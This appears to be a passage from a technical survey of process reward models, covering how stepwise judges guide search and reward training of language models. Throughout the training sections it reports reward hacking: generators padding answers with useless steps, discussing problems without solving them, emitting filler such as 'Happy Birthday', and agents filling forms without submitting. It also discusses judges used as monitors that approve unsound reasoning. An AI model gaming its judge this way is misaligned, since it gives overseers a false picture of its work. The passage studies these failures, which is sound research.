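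Yu, Wu and Block instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the generator. When the network predicts these features badly, the answer is probably unlike the text on which the reward model is reliable, so the program subtracts a penalty that grows with the prediction error. This raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 71.5% to 81.1% at n = 512.

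On BIG-Bench Hard, the same correction raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%. The small network had been trained only on grade-school mathematics. On these unfamiliar tasks, the reward model's scores made the choice worse, and no amount of softening the scores can make such a judge useful.

### Keeping different paths alive

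Taking the top score at each step also leaves a search with nearly identical paths. Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter diffusion language model. On grade-school problems, the guided method ran eight versions, kept the highest-scoring one partway through, and continued from eight copies of it. All the methods in the table used about the same amount of computation, and the same stepwise judge made the final choice.

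| Method | Distinct answers per problem | Problems with a right answer among the eight | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent answers | 4.31 | 81.1% | 42.8% |
| Keeping only the top score | 1.75 | 67.3% | 65.2% |
| Particle filtering | 3.95 | 77.9% | 65.5% |

Particle filtering restored most of the lost variety, but final accuracy hardly changed because the stepwise judge was poor at choosing among finished answers. A judge trained only on finished answers reached 75.1% accuracy when choosing among the eight independent answers. Zhan and colleagues did not report a test combining that judge with particle filtering, which is an obvious next step.

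Their results on short programming tasks separate the two problems. The stepwise judge chose well among finished programs, with an accuracy of 65.5%. When the same judge guided the writing, accuracy was only 50.9%, so discarding unfinished programs lowered accuracy by almost 15 points.

Discarding versions is riskiest early on. When most of the text was still blank, the judge ranked a version that would end correctly above one that would end incorrectly just 54% of the time, close to chance. Near the end, it did so 77% of the time. Keeping more versions reduces the risk. At a check halfway through, keeping only the top version removed every path to a right answer 37% of the time, compared with 23% for keeping two and 10% for keeping four.

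*PRM-BAS* (2025) starts beam search with a wide beam and narrows it as the judge has more text to assess. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) keeps earlier prefixes available so the program can return to one it passed over. A wide beam alone is not always enough. In Rohatgi and colleagues' example of 20 random digits, the width that beam search needs grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

A program can also choose the surviving prefixes as a group. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, start from the assumption that a judge makes similar errors on similar text. If it overrates one prefix, it probably overrates the near copies too, so a beam full of copies depends on a single judgement. Their program picks the group with the highest value of

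sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities)

The second sum runs over every ordered pair of prefixes in the group, including each prefix paired with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 for unrelated prefixes to 1 for identical ones. B reflects how wrong the judge's scores might be.

Suppose B = 0.3 and the program can keep two prefixes. If the two are near copies of each other and score 0.80 each, their similarities sum to 4 and the group is worth 1.60 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.00. Replacing one copy with an unrelated prefix that scores 0.70 lowers the sum of similarities to 2 and raises the group's worth to 1.50 − 0.3 × 1.41 = 1.08. The program therefore keeps the more varied pair despite its lower total score.

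With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 64 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy on MATH500 from 76.6% to 78.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and from 66.4% to 70.2% for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Best-of-64 scored 76.8% and 65.8%, roughly level with ordinary beam search and below beam search with the penalty. Joo and Klabjan also report average gains of 17 to 35%, but these are relative improvements and depend heavily on AIME sets of only 30 problems, where solving one more problem makes a large difference.

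A selection rule can't add variety if the generator keeps writing the same solution. For such generators, *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) adds a planning stage that coordinates the reasoning paths before the generator starts solving the problem.

### When it is safe to stop

Some systems have no fixed number of candidates. The generator keeps making proposals until the judge scores one well enough. If the judge passes 2% of wrong proposals, a run of fifty wrong ones has a 64% chance of including at least one that passes. The risk grows if the generator uses the judge's feedback, because it may learn to raise the score without correcting the fault.

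Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, devised a stopping rule that limits wrong acceptances however the generator adapts during the run. It requires a record of past runs in which a reliable check has labelled every proposal right or wrong. For a single accepted answer, a simplified version works as follows:

1. The program takes the judge's latest scores and computes L, an estimate of how much more typical they are of right proposals than of wrong ones.
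2. It computes the same quantity for the m wrong proposals made at the same round of past runs.
3. It calculates the strength of the evidence that the new proposal is right:

E = (m + 1) · L_new / (L_new + sum of the m past values)

4. It accepts the proposal if E is above a threshold.

If the new proposal is wrong, nothing distinguishes it from the m past ones, so its average share of the total is 1/(m + 1) and E averages 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1 in 500 chance of reaching 500. With a threshold of 500, the chance of a wrong acceptance over 50 rounds is therefore at most 50/500, or 10%. This bound holds even if each proposal depends on all the earlier scores.

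A threshold this high needs a lot of data because E can't exceed m + 1. With 100 past runs, it could never reach 500. Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to find out how far they can relax the rule without exceeding the error limit. In a simulation where the judge's scores gradually drifted away from the truth, the rate of wrong acceptances was 8.2%, against a limit of 10%.

They also tested the rule on protein design, using 300 labelled runs for each of two generators. They did not test it on language models. The guarantee assumes that the new run resembles the past ones, so a new subject or generator would require new labels. The guarantee doesn't yet cover searches that branch and discard paths, such as beam search.

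### Symptoms, causes and remedies

A developer can check for most of these problems by running the search at several widths on a small set of questions with known answers and recording the scores, the accuracy and the number of distinct answers.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise as the search widens, but accuracy stays flat or falls | The program is selecting text that the judge overrates | Use the width or n at which accuracy peaks; soften the selection; lower the scores of unusual answers |
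| Widening changes nothing, and the top scores are almost tied | The judge's errors are larger than the differences between candidates | Improve the judge before widening; use fewer candidates until then |
| The surviving paths are nearly identical | The program keeps only top scores, or the generator repeats one approach | Use particle filtering; penalise similar prefixes; plan different approaches in advance |
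| The generator writes good early steps, but the program discards them | The judge is unreliable on short prefixes | Start with a wide beam and narrow it; keep earlier prefixes available |
| The search works on familiar problems but fails on new subjects | The judge's training data doesn't cover the new subjects | Compare the judge with random selection on the new subject; retrain it if it does no better; use a majority vote in the meantime |
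| Long revision loops accept more wrong answers | Repeated attempts find the judge's errors, or the generator adapts to them | Check accepted answers with a different judge; set the stopping rule from labelled past runs |

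## Using a stepwise judge to train the generator

A judge that guides a generator has to run every time the generator writes an answer. Training can instead change the generator's weights so that it writes good steps more often without help. A judge of unfinished text can contribute to this training in three ways. Its step scores can serve as rewards that the generator is trained to increase. It can guide the generator to better answers, which the generator then learns to imitate. Or it can select training data from answers that the generator wrote unguided, as StepWiser's judge did. Most published experiments use step scores as rewards.

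### Which line was at fault

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each one a reward score. With GRPO, a widely used method, training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the reward depends only on the final result, every token in an answer gets the same adjustment.

Suppose the generator gives this answer to the bakery problem:

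1. 3 × 12 = 36 rolls.
2. 36 − 20 = 14 rolls left.
3. 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 bags.

The answer is wrong, so training makes all three lines less likely, including the correct first one. A judge that predicts success makes it possible to score each line separately. In the earlier example, the chance of success was about 43% at the start, 80% after the first line, 10% after the second and 0% after the third. Rewarding each line by the change in this chance gives about +37, −70 and −10 points, so training encourages the first line and discourages the other two, especially the second.

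The generator can learn the same thing from final rewards over many answers, because those that start with 36 succeed more often, but with step rewards it can learn this from a single failed answer.

### Why adding up step scores fails

The obvious way to use a process reward model, adding its step scores to the reward for a right answer, can reward a padded wrong solution more than a short correct one. Suppose each line scores 0.9 and a right answer earns 5 points. A correct three-line solution then totals 7.7, while a wrong solution with ten true but useless lines, such as "Each tray holds 12 rolls", gets 9 points from those lines alone.

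*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the generator wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and later steps that were a single word or an emoji. The total reward was 146. The judge's training labels had counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeded, so useless steps could easily be labeled correct.

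Two corrections have been tried. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score below the threshold are penalized and the rest get zero. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The differences add up to the first step's score because the later scores cancel.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
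| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers plus step scores | 11.2% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The third figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell in later passes. The corrections prevented the collapse, but the best version scored less than a point higher than training that rewarded only right answers.

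Agents can exploit step rewards in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds removes that incentive, but then an agent that always fails at first gets no reward to learn from. The suggested compromise is to reward verified progress throughout and to make rewards for efficiency depend on success.

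### Rewarding progress

Rewarding the change in the chance of success avoids the padding problem, because a useless line leaves that chance unchanged and gets no reward. Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with the same score they used for search, which adds the generator's chance of success to a multiple of the progress measured with a second model. Measuring progress with the generator itself would add no information, because standard reinforcement learning already compares the outcome after each step with the average outcome before it.

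They trained generators of 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training with progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% compared with training with an outcome reward model, and it needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better second model for both generators. Both generators soon surpassed it, but the judge trained on its rollouts continued to help.

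Progress rewards also preserved variety in the generator's answers. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller generator trained on outcome rewards was less likely to find a right answer than the fine-tuned model was before reinforcement learning. The generator trained on progress rewards did not have this problem, probably because it was rewarded for promising steps in failed answers.

The generator learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" when its reward was the second model's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance. If the second model would succeed 80% of the time both before and after that line, the line earns 0.8 when the reward is the chance of success and 0 when the reward is the change.

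### Letting the worst step decide

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids padding by using the lowest step score as the reward for the whole answer. Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame from the judge. The 7-billion-parameter judge was good at finding errors, scoring 57.5 on ProcessBench.

When a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained on summed scores, its training collapsed after about 25 updates. One cause was that the judge scored preparatory remarks higher than attempts at a solution, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. Training with the worst-step rule reached the same accuracy as training on right answers, in about 30% as many updates.

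The improvement didn't last when the generator was trained without true answers. After about 270 updates, it began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The judge processes text from left to right, so its scores could not reflect the fact that no solution would follow. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

Across five problem sets, the generator averaged 48.3% accuracy when trained with right-answer rewards, 49.3% with worst-step rewards and 53.3% with the mixture. Most of the mixture's lead came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Without AMC23, all three averages are between 45% and 46%. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, however, the mixture still led by about 2.5 points when AMC23 was excluded.

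### A proof checker in the loop

A proof checker can judge steps without being trained. In Lean, the generator writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports whether each tactic is valid and how many goals remain to be proved. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, used these reports to train an existing generator, ReProver. At each point in a known proof, the generator proposed eight tactics. An invalid tactic earned 0, and a valid one earned

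2 · log(1 + e^(d/2))

where d is the number of goals before the tactic minus the number after it.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed tactics that were valid | 40.8% | 51.0% |
| Points in a proof with no valid proposal | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| Theorems proved, random test set | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Theorems proved, harder test set | 40.9% | 41.1% |

The trained generator needed up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems, but it proved hardly any more of them. The reward may be one reason. A tactic that closes a goal earns 1.95, and one that leaves the number of goals unchanged earns 1.39. Induction splits one goal into two and earns only 0.95, although the proof may need it. The program looks only one step ahead, so it can't give credit for what the split makes possible. The trained generator did fail more often on theorems that needed more than one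 step.

Training on validity alone did worse. Rajaee and colleagues found that it raised the share of valid tactics to 44.8% but lowered the share of theorems proved to about 51%. Lean's checks were correct for every tactic, so the problem was what the reward measured.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, lists process reward models among its developers' unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

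- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

The first two problems also affect guided generation, where the developers consider such judges useful. The third is more serious in training, because training can teach the generator to exploit a judge's mistake in every answer, whereas a search that exploits it spoils only one. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes learned process rewards as problematic when used as the main reward.

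The developers instead relied mainly on rules and known answers to reward results. They give no measurements for the failed attempts and say these failures don't prove the approach can't work. The word "inevitably" fits Cheng and colleagues' runs without true answers, but it is too strong for their main mixed run, which combined some true answers with the worst-step rule and remained stable. A mixed run with summed scores collapsed after about 25 updates, so including true answers was not enough to prevent collapse.

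### Long tasks in 2026

Step rewards should help most when a task is long and success is rare. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this with a 9-billion-parameter agent that edits film trailers. A prompted model judged every turn, and a different model scored the finished work when a program couldn't do so alone.

With a constant weight on the judge's scores, the agent first learned to use its tools better and to look at the footage. Later it reasoned at excessive length, repeated tool calls, and completed fewer tasks, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. Zhao and colleagues therefore reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The agent then scored 0.447 overall, compared with 0.413 when trained on outcome rewards alone and 0.284 before training.

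The gain was largest on the longest type of task, which averaged more than 60 turns. The score was 0.293 with the fading judge, 0.239 with the constant one and 0.201 with outcome rewards alone. This type of task has no automatic check, so the score depends entirely on the same model that supplied the outcome reward during training.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write interactive web pages, mostly small games. The generator has 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. The judge evaluates each page step by step after it is finished. An agent clicks and types for up to eight turns, a prompted model scores the result of each action, and a final assessment combines those scores.

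To assign credit within the code, the program records which functions ran during each successful action. If the page is better than average, the code that directly carried out the action gets 1.5 times as much credit as unused code, before rescaling. If the page is worse than average, that code gets half as much blame as unused code.

| Training | Looks of games | Function of games | Accuracy on ordinary web pages |
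|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 56.1 | 48.8% |
| Judge alone | 71.3 | 60.5 | 52.2% |
| Plus comparison with reference screenshots | 82.3 | 58.2 | 56.8% |
| Plus credit for the code that ran | 87.5 | 63.2 | 56.9% |

When trained with the judge alone, the generator made simpler, uglier games that worked better. Penalizing output that looked worse than a reference page stopped this. Tracing the code cut the updates needed to reach a similar reward by a factor of about 1.8. It barely changed final accuracy on ordinary web pages but improved the games on both measures.

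### Approving the method

A final reward reinforces correct answers even when the generator reaches them by a method its overseers would reject. Step rewards let the overseers approve the method as well. Lightman and colleagues described this as a safety advantage because it encourages reasoning that people can follow and have endorsed.

That advantage depends on what the judge measures. Progress rewards reinforce any step that makes a right answer more likely, and Setlur and colleagues note that a generator may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find a right answer. An unacceptable shortcut could therefore earn a high progress reward. To control how the generator reaches its answers, overseers need a judge that assesses whether each step is acceptable, even if a judge of progress would produce a more accurate generator.

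Training against such a judge also makes its approval weaker evidence that a step is sound. The generator at first produces convincing but unsound steps by accident, but training may make them common by rewarding the ones the judge approves. If an overseer uses the same judge for training and monitoring, approval could rise as the reasoning gets worse. A separate check that isn't part of the reward is more likely to reveal the problem.

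### Approved code that cannot run

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how far a judge's approval of code can diverge from the code's validity. The study repeated an evaluation of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 421 programming problems: the original, one trained with rewards from running tests, and one trained with rewards from a language-model judge. The evaluation used a 72-billion-parameter judge that read only finished code and did not run it.

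The share of the judge-trained model's answers that were empty or invalid Python rose from 0.4% in the first evaluation to 66.9% in the second, mostly because of an extra or mismatched closing bracket. Yet the share of problems for which the judge approved at least one of 32 answers fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. The judge approved 61% of the invalid answers.

With 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one answer for 96.4% of problems, but only 28.3% had an answer that passed the tests. Part of that gap comes from the tests, since many prompts omitted the function name that the tests required. Answers with invalid syntax are clearer evidence of the judge's mistakes, because they could not run at all.

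The study doesn't establish that training against a judge caused the damage. The model trained on test results failed in almost the same way, with 63.0% of its answers invalid, compared with 0.4% for the original model. Fetanat could not determine the cause, and a fault in loading the trained models remains possible. The results support running a syntax check alongside the judge. The check takes little computation and would have exposed the failure immediately.

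### Taking the judge away

In principle, a generator that learned to imitate samples from the tilted distribution perfectly would produce that distribution without the judge. In the bakery problem, it would write 36 in the first line 94% of the time.

Imitation is imperfect in practice, and small errors matter more once nothing catches them. If the trained generator gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes eight steps without an error only 66% of the time. The training answers may not teach it to recover from errors, because the guiding program usually deletes rejected steps. The generator also learns any mistakes that the judge approved.

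The DeepSeek developers tried a version of this. They used Monte Carlo tree search with a value model to find answers, trained the generator and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. The search could improve answers while it ran, but they found it hard to keep improving the models this way. Limiting how far each prefix could branch sometimes trapped the search among poor solutions, and the value model was difficult to train. They give no figures for the trained generator without the search, so we can't tell how much of the benefit the generator kept.

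The evidence is better for generators trained on rewards. Setlur and colleagues measured gains in accuracy without using a judge at test time. Wang and colleagues' trained model scored 75.3 on games at the first attempt, while the original model needed two rounds of the judge's feedback to reach 75.2. Feedback still helped the trained model, but three rounds raised its score by only 1.6 points, to 76.9.
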